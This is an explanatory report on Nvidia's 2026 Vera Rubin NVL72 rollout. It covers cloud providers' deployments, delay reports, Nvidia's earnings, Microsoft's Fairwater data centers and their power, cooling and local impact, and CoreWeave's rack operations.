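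Oracle and Google reached general availability sooner. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces Nvidia's results release of 17 November, lists as generally available both Oracle's NVL72 systems and Google's A5X, the instance that Ineffable Intelligence had been using since July. Google got there at most four months after its first outside customer, and Oracle about five months after the first photographs. In January, Nvidia had mentioned both companies only in passing but had included Microsoft in the opening summary.

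Google rents out A5X as bare metal, meaning customers get the whole machine without a layer of Google's software dividing it up. The network is designed to connect up to tens of thousands of Rubin GPUs at one site and nearly a million across several sites. Neither Google nor Oracle has published how many GPUs it has installed.

Nebius was still on Nvidia's list of running racks in November, but Nvidia didn't announce general availability there. Nscale, a British neocloud, switched on its first systems only that month. According to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*, Nscale is using racks built by Dell and expects to install more around the world in the coming months. Nscale didn't disclose which of its data centers has the first racks.

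Among the neoclouds, Lambda's status is the least clear. Nvidia named it as an early adopter of its optical network switches in May and July, and as a user of its security features in May, but left it off both lists of clouds with running racks. A company can install the switches without owning a Vera Rubin rack, so there is little evidence that Lambda has one running.

Amazon Web Services is also missing from both lists, though elsewhere in the November release Nvidia counts it among the companies building with Vera CPUs. Nvidia introduced the November list with "including", so a missing name doesn't prove that a company had no racks. The only company on that list from outside the January group of eight clouds is SpaceXSI, where racks were "coming online soon".

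| Cloud company | Earliest dated sign of a rack | Stage reached by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | March: bring-up for validation | production systems since August, preview for customers |
| CoreWeave | by 18 June: rack received for testing | validated by 21 July, racks running |
| Oracle | by 18 June: rack received for testing | general availability |
| Google | by 21 July: running for one customer | general availability |
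| Nebius | by 24 July: first rack received | racks running |
| Nscale | November: first systems switched on | first systems running, more planned |
| Lambda | none published | not on Nvidia's lists of running racks |

In January Nvidia promised that eight clouds would be among the first to deploy Vera Rubin in 2026. Six of them had working racks by the end of November. Among the five on Nvidia's July list, starting earlier did not reliably mean opening to customers earlier. Microsoft was months ahead of Oracle and Google in March, but it was behind both in November.

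### The delay reports

During the year, several reports claimed that Nvidia's new machines were running late. They concern two different products, which are easy to confuse.

Some reports of delays were about Vera Rubin itself. When asked about them at an event in Japan, Huang said they were "not true", that Vera Rubin was already in production and that "giant amounts" were on the way. Tom's Hardware, which took the quotation from Bloomberg, noted that this only repeated what Nvidia had confirmed in January and February. It gave no details of the reported delay, such as a faulty part or a new date.

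Huang's denial has held up fairly well. In January, Nvidia promised products for the second half of 2026, and in May it promised production shipments for the fall. Microsoft had production systems in August, and two cloud providers had reached general availability by mid-November. Racks might still have slipped some weeks behind a private schedule without outsiders being able to tell. Nvidia kept to its public dates, though it missed part of its specification, lowering the bandwidth figures in the fall.

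The more detailed allegations were about Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, which Nvidia plans for 2027. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that Nvidia had delayed Kyber, the rack designed for it, by more than a year, from 2027 to 2028. Kyber was to connect 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs over NVLink, twice as many as today's rack. SemiAnalysis said the rack's midplane, a large and complicated circuit board that carries fast signals between its parts, was too hard to manufacture. It didn't allege that the chips were defective.

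Kyber's full name, Kyber NVL144, is easy to confuse with Nvidia's 2025 name for what is now the NVL72. A headline about a late "NVL144" can therefore seem to be about the racks at Microsoft and CoreWeave when it is about Kyber, which nobody has yet.

Nvidia had alternatives to Kyber, according to SemiAnalysis, but they ran into trouble too:

- The NVL72x2 would have put two racks of the current type back to back, joined by copper. Customers rejected the unusual layout and Nvidia cancelled it. SemiAnalysis didn't give their objections, but Tom's Hardware suggested that maintenance, cooling and cabling could have been among them.
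- The NVL576 was to connect eight racks with optical links built in next to the switch chips. Nvidia had either postponed it or would ship it only in small numbers, because the optics weren't working well enough.

According to a separate report, Nvidia was cutting the Rubin Ultra chip from four pieces of computing silicon to two, which would roughly halve its projected performance.

If all this is right, Nvidia's customers will be able to connect at most 72 GPUs over NVLink until some time in 2028. Tom's Hardware compared that with AMD's planned Mega Pod, which would connect up to 256 processors, and with Google's TPU 8i, which connects more than 1,000. A larger group isn't necessarily faster, because one Rubin GPU may do more work than one of Google's chips. Group size matters most for very large mixture-of-experts models.

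Huang didn't address Kyber in Japan, and reporters may not have asked him. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that "our roadmap is intact", which neither confirms nor denies the report, since it could mean that every product will still appear but not necessarily on its original date. In November, according to Kerravala, Nvidia still planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, but it could sell that chip in racks of 72 and release Kyber a year later. None of this affects deliveries of the standard rack, though it may give customers less reason to wait for its successor.

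### How much has Nvidia shipped?

On 17 November, Nvidia reported results for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Among the main points in the release, it said the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped".

Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion that quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That was a little under a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data center revenue, so most of what Nvidia sold was still older hardware, mainly Blackwell. Data center revenue rose by about $19 billion from the previous quarter, so Vera Rubin accounted for all of the growth, and other data center sales were roughly flat or slightly down.

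Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history. Blackwood (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the company published no shipment count or average price. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the record is due to more machines and how much to a higher price for each.

Bernstein expected the price of a rack to reach $9.1 million. If Nvidia had earned the whole $20 billion from racks at that price, it would have sold roughly 2,200 of them, containing about 79,000 Superchips, or 158,000 GPUs. The true number could be higher, because server makers build the racks and keep part of the price, and because early racks may have cost less. It could also be lower, because the $20 billion may include separate CPUs, network equipment and eight-GPU servers.

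If Nvidia received only half of Bernstein's price for each rack, it would have shipped about 4,400 racks, with some 158,000 Superchips. Even this total, for all customers together, is below 200,000, the minimum that "hundreds of thousands" implies for Microsoft's Fairwater sites. The total excludes deliveries since 25 October, but one quarter of production was not enough to carry out the largest of the January plans.

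Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter that ends in January 2027. That would be 12% more than in the previous quarter, but only about 4% more per week, because the new quarter is a week longer. Nvidia doesn't divide the forecast between Blackwell and Rubin, so a rapid switch from one to the other might not be visible in the total. In the forecast, the company assumes no revenue from AI processors in Chinese data centers.

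### Memory and other limits

Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. On sales of $130 billion, the drop would amount to more than $4 billion in one quarter. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following financial year, which suggests that it wants customers to cover some of those costs.

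Memory is a likely cause. A full NVL72 rack has 20.7 TB of fast memory on its GPUs and up to 54 TB of ordinary memory beside its CPUs, or as much as 75 TB in total, so higher memory prices raise the cost of every rack. Blackwood named memory costs, system complexity and the supply of parts as open questions for cloud operators and investors.

It is less clear whether a memory shortage has held back shipments. Nvidia didn't name any one part as the bottleneck in its results, but it did announce plans with six suppliers to expand "critical manufacturing capabilities". Amkor and Siliconware package finished chips, King Yuan tests them, and Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make products including the small layered boards on which the chips sit. None of the six makes memory chips. Nvidia therefore probably expects shortages in packaging, testing and these boards, among other areas.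 The evidence about memory's price is stronger than the evidence about its supply.

Nvidia is reserving capacity a long way ahead. Shilov put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than four times its revenue for the quarter. Kress told investors that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next financial year from 70% to about 75%, which suggests it doesn't expect its suppliers to limit it severely. But the forecast covers all of Nvidia's products and customers, and doesn't include delivery dates for individual customers.

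## What is Microsoft's Fairwater, and how much computing was planned for it?

Fairwater is a family of data centers that Microsoft designed for AI. Two are operating, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia, and Microsoft opened both with Nvidia's Blackwell machines. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that Fairwater would "scale to hundreds of thousands" of Vera Rubin Superchips, the only quantity it gave for any customer. Read literally, that means at least 200,000. The racks for that many would probably draw more power than all the computers now at both sites, so most of the racks would have to go into buildings that Microsoft hasn't finished.

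### Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft unveiled the Wisconsin site in September 2025. It covers 315 acres (1.3 square kilometres) and has three buildings with a combined 1.2 million square feet under roof, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). Foxconn, a supplier to Apple, had planned a factory on the land but gave up, according to CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*.

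The Atlanta site was the second Fairwater site Microsoft announced but the first to begin operating, in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. It is in the town of Fayetteville. The developer QTS built it and Microsoft is the tenant, according to *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers.

Microsoft began switching on equipment at the Wisconsin site in April 2026. On 23 June, Microsoft (2026) announced that construction of the first facility was complete and that it was "fully operational", with nearly 550 full-time employees. The company called this ahead of schedule. It was ahead of the company's 2023 timetable, which had the buildings ready in late 2026, but less clearly ahead of its September 2025 promise to have the site online in "early 2026".

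Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at the opening that Wisconsin was now home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer". Outside estimates don't support this. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, at 369 megawatts (MW). Its figure for Atlanta is 636 MW, so Wisconsin was the smaller of Microsoft's two Fairwaters. By November, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that three data centers used by other companies had more than 800 MW each. Epoch AI works from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, and its numbers could be well off. CRN gives 337.6 MW for Wisconsin, and *Mount Pleasant*, a page of notes on the site's construction, gives 450 MW, both below Epoch AI's figure for Atlanta.

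Microsoft hasn't published an exact number of GPUs for either site, but its design figure of about 140 kilowatts (kW) per rack allows a rough estimate. At that rate, Wisconsin's 369 MW would run about 2,600 Blackwell racks, or 190,000 GPUs, and Atlanta's 636 MW would run about 4,500 racks, or 327,000 GPUs. Microsoft has repeatedly described the Wisconsin facility as having "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, which is slightly too high if Epoch AI's power figure is right.

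### Two floors of racks

Microsoft designed most of Fairwater around the need to keep GPUs close together. During training, GPUs constantly exchange results, and a signal takes about five nanoseconds to travel each metre of cable. Longer cables also cost more and fail more often. Microsoft therefore put the racks on two floors, so that each rack can connect to racks above or below it as well as beside it. This made the building harder to design, because cables and coolant pipes have to pass between floors and the upper floor has to support the machines. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, so the upgrade also depends on how much weight that floor can hold.

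Each row of racks in the halls can draw about 1,360 kW, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). That is enough for nine racks at the full 140 kW, or ten that draw slightly less.

Water carries heat away from the chips in a closed loop. Microsoft fills the pipes once, and the same water circulates between the chips and the cooling plant without evaporating. The first fill at Atlanta took about as much water as 20 homes use in a year. Microsoft expects the water to last six years or more and will replace it only if its chemistry deteriorates. In Wisconsin, the hot water flows to cooling fins along the sides of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, chill it. This system cools more than 90% of the site's capacity. The rest, which consists of ordinary servers, uses outside air and needs water only on the hottest days. A closed loop saves water but needs large fans and chillers,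 which use electricity and make noise.

Microsoft chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid and says it can get "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning power 99.99% of the time (less than an hour of outages a year) for what it would normally pay for 99.9% (almost nine hours). It therefore left out the generators, backup batteries and duplicate power cords that usually protect a data center's machines, at least for the GPUs. The risk is more acceptable for training than for a bank's payment system, because engineers save copies of a model as it trains and can restart from the latest one. The Wisconsin site does have backup generators, which Epoch AI identified in satellite images.

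Microsoft and its suppliers also developed several ways to reduce the swings in power demand during large training jobs. Software gives the GPUs extra work during pauses, so that demand doesn't drop as far. The GPUs can also limit their own power, and energy storage at the site absorbs some of the remaining swings. The extra work wastes electricity, which is presumably why Microsoft points out that the storage works "without utilizing excess power".

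### How two distant sites can train one model

Microsoft calls the linked sites a "superfactory". A normal cloud data center runs millions of separate applications for many customers. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, said the superfactory is "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware", which may be in different U.S. states.

In each training step, every GPU processes its own slice of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs then share their results, and all of them update the model before the next step begins. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, noted that one slow connection can leave the rest of the GPUs idle. Microsoft spreads the work across multiple sites because it can't find enough land and power at any single location, despite this strong reason to keep the GPUs together.

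The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Light in a glass fiber travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message needs at least six milliseconds each way, and more if the cable doesn't run straight. Inside a rack, messages take millionths of a second. GPUs at different sites therefore can't work together as closely as GPUs in the same rack. A natural solution is for each site to keep a complete copy of the model, combine its own GPUs' results locally and send only the total to the other site. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the total would still be 2 terabytes per exchange. Microsoft hasn't published its method or the capacity of the link.

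The link is a network called the AI WAN (wide area network), which carries only AI traffic. Microsoft laid some of the fiber for it and reused some that it had bought years earlier. The company says it deployed 120,000 miles of fiber, which lengthened its whole network by more than a quarter in a year. Microsoft describes that fiber as spread across the United States, although SiliconANGLE placed all of it at the Atlanta facility.

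The AI WAN also connects older supercomputers, so Microsoft can put Vera Rubin racks in one building and have them share work with Blackwell racks elsewhere. In a single training job, the faster machines might have to wait for the slower ones, so it would make more sense to give them different tasks. For example, the new racks could train the model while the old ones generate practice data for it.

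At the Atlanta launch, Microsoft said the superfactory would take weeks to finish jobs that used to take months, and could support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. These are design goals, and the company didn't name a model it had trained across both sites or report how much the distance between them slowed training.

### Was Fairwater ready for Vera Rubin?

On the day of Nvidia's launch, Microsoft published a post arguing that its data centers could take the new racks almost at once. Its author, Rani Borkar, who runs hardware and infrastructure for Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, promised that Rubin would fit into the company's platform "without rework". Redmondmag's *Microsoft Signals Azure Datacenter Readiness for NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (2026) described this as a claim that the Fairwater sites could accommodate Rubin without significant infrastructure changes.

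But Borkar also wrote that Nvidia's newest systems require "significant upgrades in power, cooling, and performance optimization". The two statements can both be true if Microsoft had already made the upgrades, and parts of the post read as if it had. The post lists changes to the cooling loops, larger units for distributing coolant, and "high amp busways", the heavy metal bars that carry current to the racks. Elsewhere, though, Borkar wrote only that past upgrades show an "ability" to improve the sites as technology advances, which suggests that some work remained. She didn't say which changes were complete at which site.

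The claim is easiest to check against the power figures. Two months before the post, Microsoft said Fairwater was designed for about 140 kW per rack. Supermicro plans on 227 kW for a Vera Rubin rack, or 62% more. A row that still gets 1,360 kW could run about six Vera Rubin racks, down from nine or ten Blackwell racks. The heavier busways may have raised that limit, but Microsoft gave no new figure. The upgrade would be worthwhile even without more power. Microsoft rates a Vera Rubin rack at five times the speed of a GB200 rack for inference, so six of them would do about three times the inference work of the row they replaced. That is well short of the fivefold gain in the post, and part of the floor would be left empty.

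Microsoft is in a stronger position on cooling. Fairwater already has pipes to every rack and some of the largest chiller plants in the world, and Vera Rubin's 45°C coolant makes the heat easier to remove. The cooling plant has to remove as much heat as the racks draw in power, so a hall with a fixed power supply shouldn't run out of cooling before it runs out of power. But each Vera Rubin rack gives off more heat, so its pipes and pumps need more capacity even if the building's total heat stays the same.

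Microsoft also highlighted its swappable trays, which keep a broken server out of service only briefly. Microsoft probably can't upgrade a Blackwell rack to Vera Rubin one tray at a time, because the new trays depend on their own NVLink spine and switches. It would most likely have to replace the entire rack.

For **networking**, Borkar wrote that Azure's infrastructure would deliver the 1,600 gigabits per second that Rubin relies on. In November 2025, Microsoft had given the speed of Fairwater's network as 800 gigabits per second per GPU, so the sites needed faster network hardware for Rubin. Microsoft has since begun to buy it. In July, Nvidia listed Microsoft among the first to bring in its Spectrum-6 switches, each of which can handle 64 connections at 1,600 gigabits per second. Borkar also claimed that Azure had redesigned its racks for Rubin's NVLink bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second.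 This is less impressive than it sounds, because Nvidia supplies the NVLink hardware with the rack and has since lowered the bandwidth figure to 216.

Some of the remaining claims are too vague to test, such as that Microsoft had "pre-tuned" its supply chain for larger chips. Borkar also wrote that Microsoft, unlike other hyperscalers, builds "regional supercomputers rather than singular megasites". That is hard to reconcile with the company's plans for Fairwater Wisconsin, which has the largest planned capacity of any AI data center in the world in Epoch AI's November ranking.

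Microsoft was probably better prepared than a company with air-cooled halls, and its existing sites could take some Vera Rubin racks without major construction. The post doesn't establish that the sites could take hundreds of thousands of Superchips.

### How much computing is "hundreds of thousands" of Superchips?

Each NVL72 rack holds 36 Superchips, so 100,000 Superchips fill about 2,778 racks and contain 200,000 GPUs. At 50 petaflops per GPU, the total is 10 million petaflops, or 10 zettaflops. The 50-petaflop figure is Nvidia's peak rating for NVFP4 inference, and real work would run at a fraction of it.

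The next table extends this to larger numbers, with power calculated at Supermicro's 227 kW per rack. The last two rows show the figures if "Superchip" in the January announcement meant a single GPU.

| Reading of the plan | GPUs | NVL72 racks | NVFP4 inference, zettaflops | Power for the racks, MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 Superchips | 200,000 | 2,778 | 10 | 631 |
| 200,000 Superchips | 400,000 | 5,556 | 20 | 1,261 |
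| 300,000 Superchips | 600,000 | 8,333 | 30 | 1,892 |
| 100,000 single GPUs | 100,000 | 1,389 | 5 | 315 |
| 300,000 single GPUs | 300,000 | 4,167 | 15 | 946 |

Running the racks at the lower setting of 187 kW would reduce the power figures by about 18%, but including the building's other equipment would raise them again. For 300,000 Superchips, Supermicro's planning rule for whole sites gives about 2,600 MW, while Nvidia's more optimistic rule gives 1,500 MW. At the $9.1 million per rack that Bernstein expects, 200,000 Superchips would cost around $51 billion, not counting the buildings.

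Reading "Superchip" loosely, to mean a single GPU, would halve all the figures. Microsoft's January post put a Vera Rubin Superchip at 50 petaflops and a rack at 3.6 exaflops, which implies 72 Superchips per rack. But a rack has 72 GPUs and only 36 Superchips, which at 50 petaflops each would deliver 1.8 exaflops. So Microsoft was using "Superchip" in that sentence to mean a GPU.

Microsoft's past announcements suggest the same thing. The company has usually counted GPUs, and it has used the same round figure for earlier generations. When it released its service based on GB300, the newer Blackwell rack, it wrote that it had deployed tens of thousands of GPUs and expected to scale to "hundreds of thousands".

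However, the quantity for Vera Rubin comes from a release by Nvidia, which designed the Superchip and knows that it has two GPUs. The literal reading, that the number counts Superchips, is therefore still more likely. But Nvidia may well have received the number from Microsoft, and neither company has clarified it. The cautious reading is that 200,000 GPUs is the minimum and 400,000 is the figure the wording implies.

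### Where the racks could go

Epoch AI's estimates for the two working sites add up to 1,005 MW. If Microsoft replaced all the hardware in Atlanta, the site's 636 MW would run about 2,800 Vera Rubin racks, or just over 100,000 Superchips. Even both sites together would not have enough power for 200,000. Microsoft also has little reason to replace the hardware, because Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the two sites at $38 billion, and much of that was presumably for Blackwell hardware that is less than two years old and still in demand.

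This helps explain why Nvidia mentioned only "future" Fairwater sites in January, while Microsoft also named the current ones. In March, WinBuzzer's *Microsoft First to Power On NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 GPUs* (2026) reported that racks would arrive in Wisconsin and Atlanta "over the coming months". Both accounts can be right if the first racks go into spare space at the current sites and the great majority go into new buildings.

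The best-documented new building is next door to the first one in Mount Pleasant. Microsoft has committed $4 billion to it and describes it as similar in size. In June, workers were laying foundations and erecting steel, and the company expected to finish in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that it will be running by February 2027, based on the delay between land clearing at the first building and at this one, and on a Microsoft spokesperson's statement in March 2025 that the project's first phase was on track. Microsoft knows its own schedule better, but it could start up part of the building before the rest is finished. If the second building has as much power as the first, it could run about 1,600 Vera Rubin racks, or 58,000 Superchips.

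In January the village board approved site plans for up to 15 more data centers on the same campus, which Microsoft could build over the next decade, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026). Epoch AI expects nine of them by May 2028 and projects 2,263 MW of IT power for the whole campus. That would be an increase of about 1,890 MW, which is coincidentally almost exactly what 300,000 Superchips need. The date looks early, because Epoch AI assumes that the nine buildings will take two years from the earthwork it saw in May 2026. By the time they open, Nvidia will probably be selling a successor to Vera Rubin, which Microsoft may prefer to install instead.

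There may also be Fairwater sites that outsiders can't identify. In September 2025 Microsoft said it had "multiple identical Fairwater datacenters under construction" elsewhere in the United States. Atlanta turned out to be one of them. Since the January announcement, Microsoft has revealed several other large projects, but it hasn't given any of them the Fairwater name:

- In March it took two more buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, according to Fortune (2026). They will bring the campus to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts, most of it for others.
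- In June it announced a new campus in Pecos, also in Texas. Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) gives its capacity as about 2 gigawatts and calls it one of the largest single additions in the company's history. Construction will take five to seven years.
- It signed a 20-year power contract for a planned site in Indiana. Supply starts in 2028, according to DCD's *Microsoft signs 20-year power deal with Indiana utility NiSource*.

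These could all hold Vera Rubin racks or later machines, but they don't help explain how Fairwater itself would reach hundreds of thousands of Superchips soon. Based on the buildings known so far, that looks like a goal for 2028 unless an unnamed site is close to opening.

### Thirteen hours to a legal threshold

These numbers can also be compared with the computing used to train AI models. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred million billion billion), including later fine-tuning.

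Suppose that Microsoft used 100,000 Superchips, with 200,000 GPUs, to train one model. The relevant speed is Nvidia's 35-petaflop rating for NVFP4 training, which is consistent with its claim that Rubin trains 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, a 10-petaflop chip in the same format. Real training jobs get only part of the peak speed because the GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other. With 30% use, the calculation is:

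200,000 GPUs × 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.30 = 2.1 × 10²¹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 47,600 seconds, or about 13 hours

In a 30-day month, the same machines would perform 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations, 54 times the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the number format. The calculation assumes four-bit arithmetic throughout, but developers normally keep the more delicate parts of training in higher precision. If the whole job ran in 16-bit formats, where a Rubin GPU peaks at 4 petaflops, it would take almost five days. SB 53 counts operations regardless of precision, so a developer who switches to four-bit training can reach the law's threshold sooner on the same hardware. The 30% is also a guess. With faster arithmetic, chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for memory and networks, and early machines break down more often.

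The job's racks would also need about 631 MW. The first Wisconsin facility is too small for that, so Microsoft would have to use nearly all of Atlanta or spread the work over several sites, which would slow it somewhat. If "Superchip" meant a single GPU, there would be only 100,000 GPUs and the job would take 26 hours.

Fairwater's Blackwell machines are enough to train a model that passes the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the machines in Wisconsin can perform 8.82 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit formats. At 30% use, they would reach the threshold in about four and a half days. Vera Rubin would let a developer go further past it in a few months.

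### Noise, power and water

Some Wisconsin communities have met data center proposals with what Lehr calls "intense pushback" over energy and water use. People worry that utilities will charge everyone for power plants and lines built for the data centers. In Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, Smith answered that the company was paying in advance for the energy and electrical infrastructure it would use, so that the site wouldn't raise its neighbors' bills. He also promised to match every kilowatt-hour from fossil fuels with carbon-free energy supplied to the grid, partly from a new 250 MW solar project in Portage County.

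Paying for the infrastructure addresses much of the complaint about bills, though a very large customer can still push up the price of electricity itself. Solar panels in Wisconsin produce perhaps a fifth of their maximum output, averaged over a year, so the 250 MW solar project would supply about 50 MW, compared with 369 MW for the first facility's computers alone. Microsoft will need many more such projects to keep its promise, especially if it fills more buildings with Vera Rubin racks.

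Smith compared the site's annual water use to that of a typical restaurant, or of a golf course in one week of peak summer. This is plausible for a closed cooling loop, and replacing Blackwell with Vera Rubin shouldn't change it much. The comparison excludes any water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity.

The site drew complaints about noise after it started up. In April, people living north of it noticed a steady hum. Microsoft traced this to cooling fans running at high speed and adjusted them, but maintained that the noise was within the local limit. On 18 June it reported that the measures had "fully resolved the issue", citing several neighbors and its own monitoring. A month later, Microsoft wrote in *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) that it was still working on short-term measures and considering more equipment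 to reduce the sound.

By then three residents had filed a class action in federal court. They accuse Microsoft of negligence and say that constant noise from its diesel generators and cooling systems keeps them from enjoying their property, according to ServerNews' *Передовой ИИ ЦОД Microsoft Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by Wisconsin Public Radio. They also allege that much of the noise is infrasound, which is too low to hear. Village officials said they had received no formal complaints since the June repairs. Other residents objected to dust, traffic and light from the construction, which may go on from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, and some had moved away. Microsoft replied that it was working with its main contractor to limit the disruption. Its *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* (2026) lists street sweepers that run ten hours a day and tire washes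 at the exits.

In Pecos, Microsoft tried to answer such objections before construction began. It will pay for a gas power plant on the site, which will at first supply only the campus, without drawing on the public grid. It also promised in an open letter not to drive up local power prices, as The Decoder's *Microsoft is building a 2-gigawatt data center in Texas* reports. The plant protects residents' bills better than a grid connection would, but it will burn gas on a large scale. The emission controls Microsoft describes reduce nitrogen oxides, which harm health locally, but don't remove carbon dioxide.

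### What Microsoft has installed and opened to customers

Microsoft has not disclosed how many Vera Rubin systems Fairwater holds. It brought up a test rack in March. In August it received its first production systems, but said only that they were "in our datacenters". In November Salvator wrote that systems were running "in Azure data centers", without specifying whether any were at Fairwater.

Microsoft disclosed more about the previous generation. In October 2025 it announced a first production cluster with more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs, and when it made the service generally available, it reported tens of thousands in use. Microsoft may be waiting for a Vera Rubin number worth announcing, but its silence is still a reason to doubt that the total was large by late November.

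Customers can use the machines through a preview, which Microsoft and Nvidia said at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November that they were expanding. It lets customers rent virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that use all or part of a physical one. The companies published no region, price or number of machines for the preview and no date for general availability, so a company can't yet plan a project around the preview unless Microsoft has invited it to take part.

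Azure also had no speed tests of its Vera Rubin racks to show. The results in Salvator's post come from Blackwell machines, including a training test on 10,240 GPUs, the largest in that round of an industry benchmark. Microsoft and Nvidia were also still working to extend "confidential computing", which protects data and models during processing, to entire racks. That could matter to banks and governments.

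Microsoft promoted more than Vera Rubin that week. *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026) led with Maia 300, Microsoft's own AI chip. Microsoft also rents computing from other firms.

Microsoft's clearest plan outside the United States involves Mistral, the French AI company. On 21 July the two companies expanded their partnership with a "multibillion-dollar" agreement on AI infrastructure in Europe. Vera Rubin is to power Mistral's own computing service and Microsoft's European AI infrastructure, "drawing on tens of thousands of GPUs". Mistral is contributing thousands of Rubin GPUs, which will serve as a shared platform for training and inference. The plan appeals partly because European governments and regulated industries want AI that runs under European law. Mistral's models are also available through Microsoft's cloud and on machines that customers control.

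Nvidia's summary of the agreement does not specify who will own most of the GPUs, where they will be or when they will begin operating. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, they would need about 280 racks and 63 MW. That is small compared with Fairwater but would be a substantial AI data center anywhere in Europe. These GPUs would be in addition to the Fairwater plan, because all the Fairwater sites that Microsoft has described are in the United States.

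In September 2025, in the same post that introduced Fairwater, Microsoft announced a site with Nscale in Loughton, near London, that was to house Britain's largest supercomputer. The project fell behind schedule and Microsoft, which would have been its main tenant, has pulled out, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

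## What does CoreWeave do with the racks, and what have tests on them shown?

Unlike Microsoft, CoreWeave has published a speed test of its own Vera Rubin hardware, and its first customer has also reported results. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 1 June that it had brought up and validated a rack, the basis of its claim to be the first AI cloud to do so. The speed test followed in July, and on 1 October it announced that the machines were available in its cloud. Published figures for Vera Rubin's lead over Blackwell range from 1.4 to 30 times. Much of that spread comes from differences in how quickly each user is supposed to get an answer and in how old the Blackwell machine's software was.

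### Why a rack is harder to run than a server

In an older GPU cluster, the basic unit is a server with eight GPUs. If one GPU breaks, the operator takes that server out of service and moves its work to another. In an NVL72, 72 GPUs share the NVLink spine, the switches, the power supply and the coolant, so a fault in a shared part can stop all 72 GPUs. A spare tray in the next rack can't fully replace a broken one, because NVLink doesn't reach that far.

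Larger units also fail more often. If, for illustration, each GPU had a 99.9% chance of getting through a day without a fault, a server with eight GPUs would have a 99.2% chance and a rack with 72 would have a 93% chance. The server would have a fault about every four months, and the rack about every two weeks. An operator can keep two trays idle as spares, but that leaves 11% of an expensive 18-tray rack unused.

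Dividing up a rack is also awkward. If one customer's job needs 40 GPUs, 32 of the rack's 72 are left over. A second 40-GPU job has to wait for another rack or run across two racks, over a network much slower than NVLink.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that the copper spine on the first Blackwell racks had many reliability faults while Nvidia was increasing production. They expect Vera Rubin to go more smoothly because Nvidia has worked on those faults and the new trays have no internal cables.

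### From the truck to a working machine

CoreWeave's first rack used Dell servers, and it took three or four people to move it from the truck into the building, according to Wccftech's *The World’s Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin NVL72*. Once a rack is inside, technicians connect it to power, coolant and the network. Installing a tray takes about five minutes, down from two hours, according to iXBT.com's *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026), a Russian news report.

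At this stage, CoreWeave uses two pieces of its own hardware, Valvey and Racky, which it describes in a technical post from June. Valvey is a set of software-controlled valves that also measures the coolant's flow, temperature and pressure and checks for leaks. Several racks often share one coolant distribution unit, and Valvey lets CoreWeave shut off a single rack for repair while the others keep running. Racky is a controller at the top of the rack that collects readings from the power, cooling and environmental sensors. It gives every rack the same software interface, so CoreWeave's programs can manage a thousand racks the way they manage one.

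The next step is firmware, the low-level software stored in each component. The GPUs, CPUs, network cards and NVLink switches all have their own, and a rack can run slowly or fail its tests if the versions don't match. CoreWeave has published little about how it handles this step on Vera Rubin, but it has described the Rack LifeCycle Controller, the program that coordinates the whole process. The controller treats the rack as a single unit and checks that it is ready before any customer's work runs on it, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Vows Early Deployment of NVIDIA Rubin*.

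Racks also have to be tested together, usually by making all the GPUs exchange data at once and looking for links that are slower than the rest. CoreWeave connects racks with Nvidia's InfiniBand by default, and offers Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet to customers who want very large clusters. The Ethernet network gives each GPU 1,600 gigabits per second. CoreWeave divides the traffic among several parallel networks, or "planes", and can enlarge each plane by adding switches.

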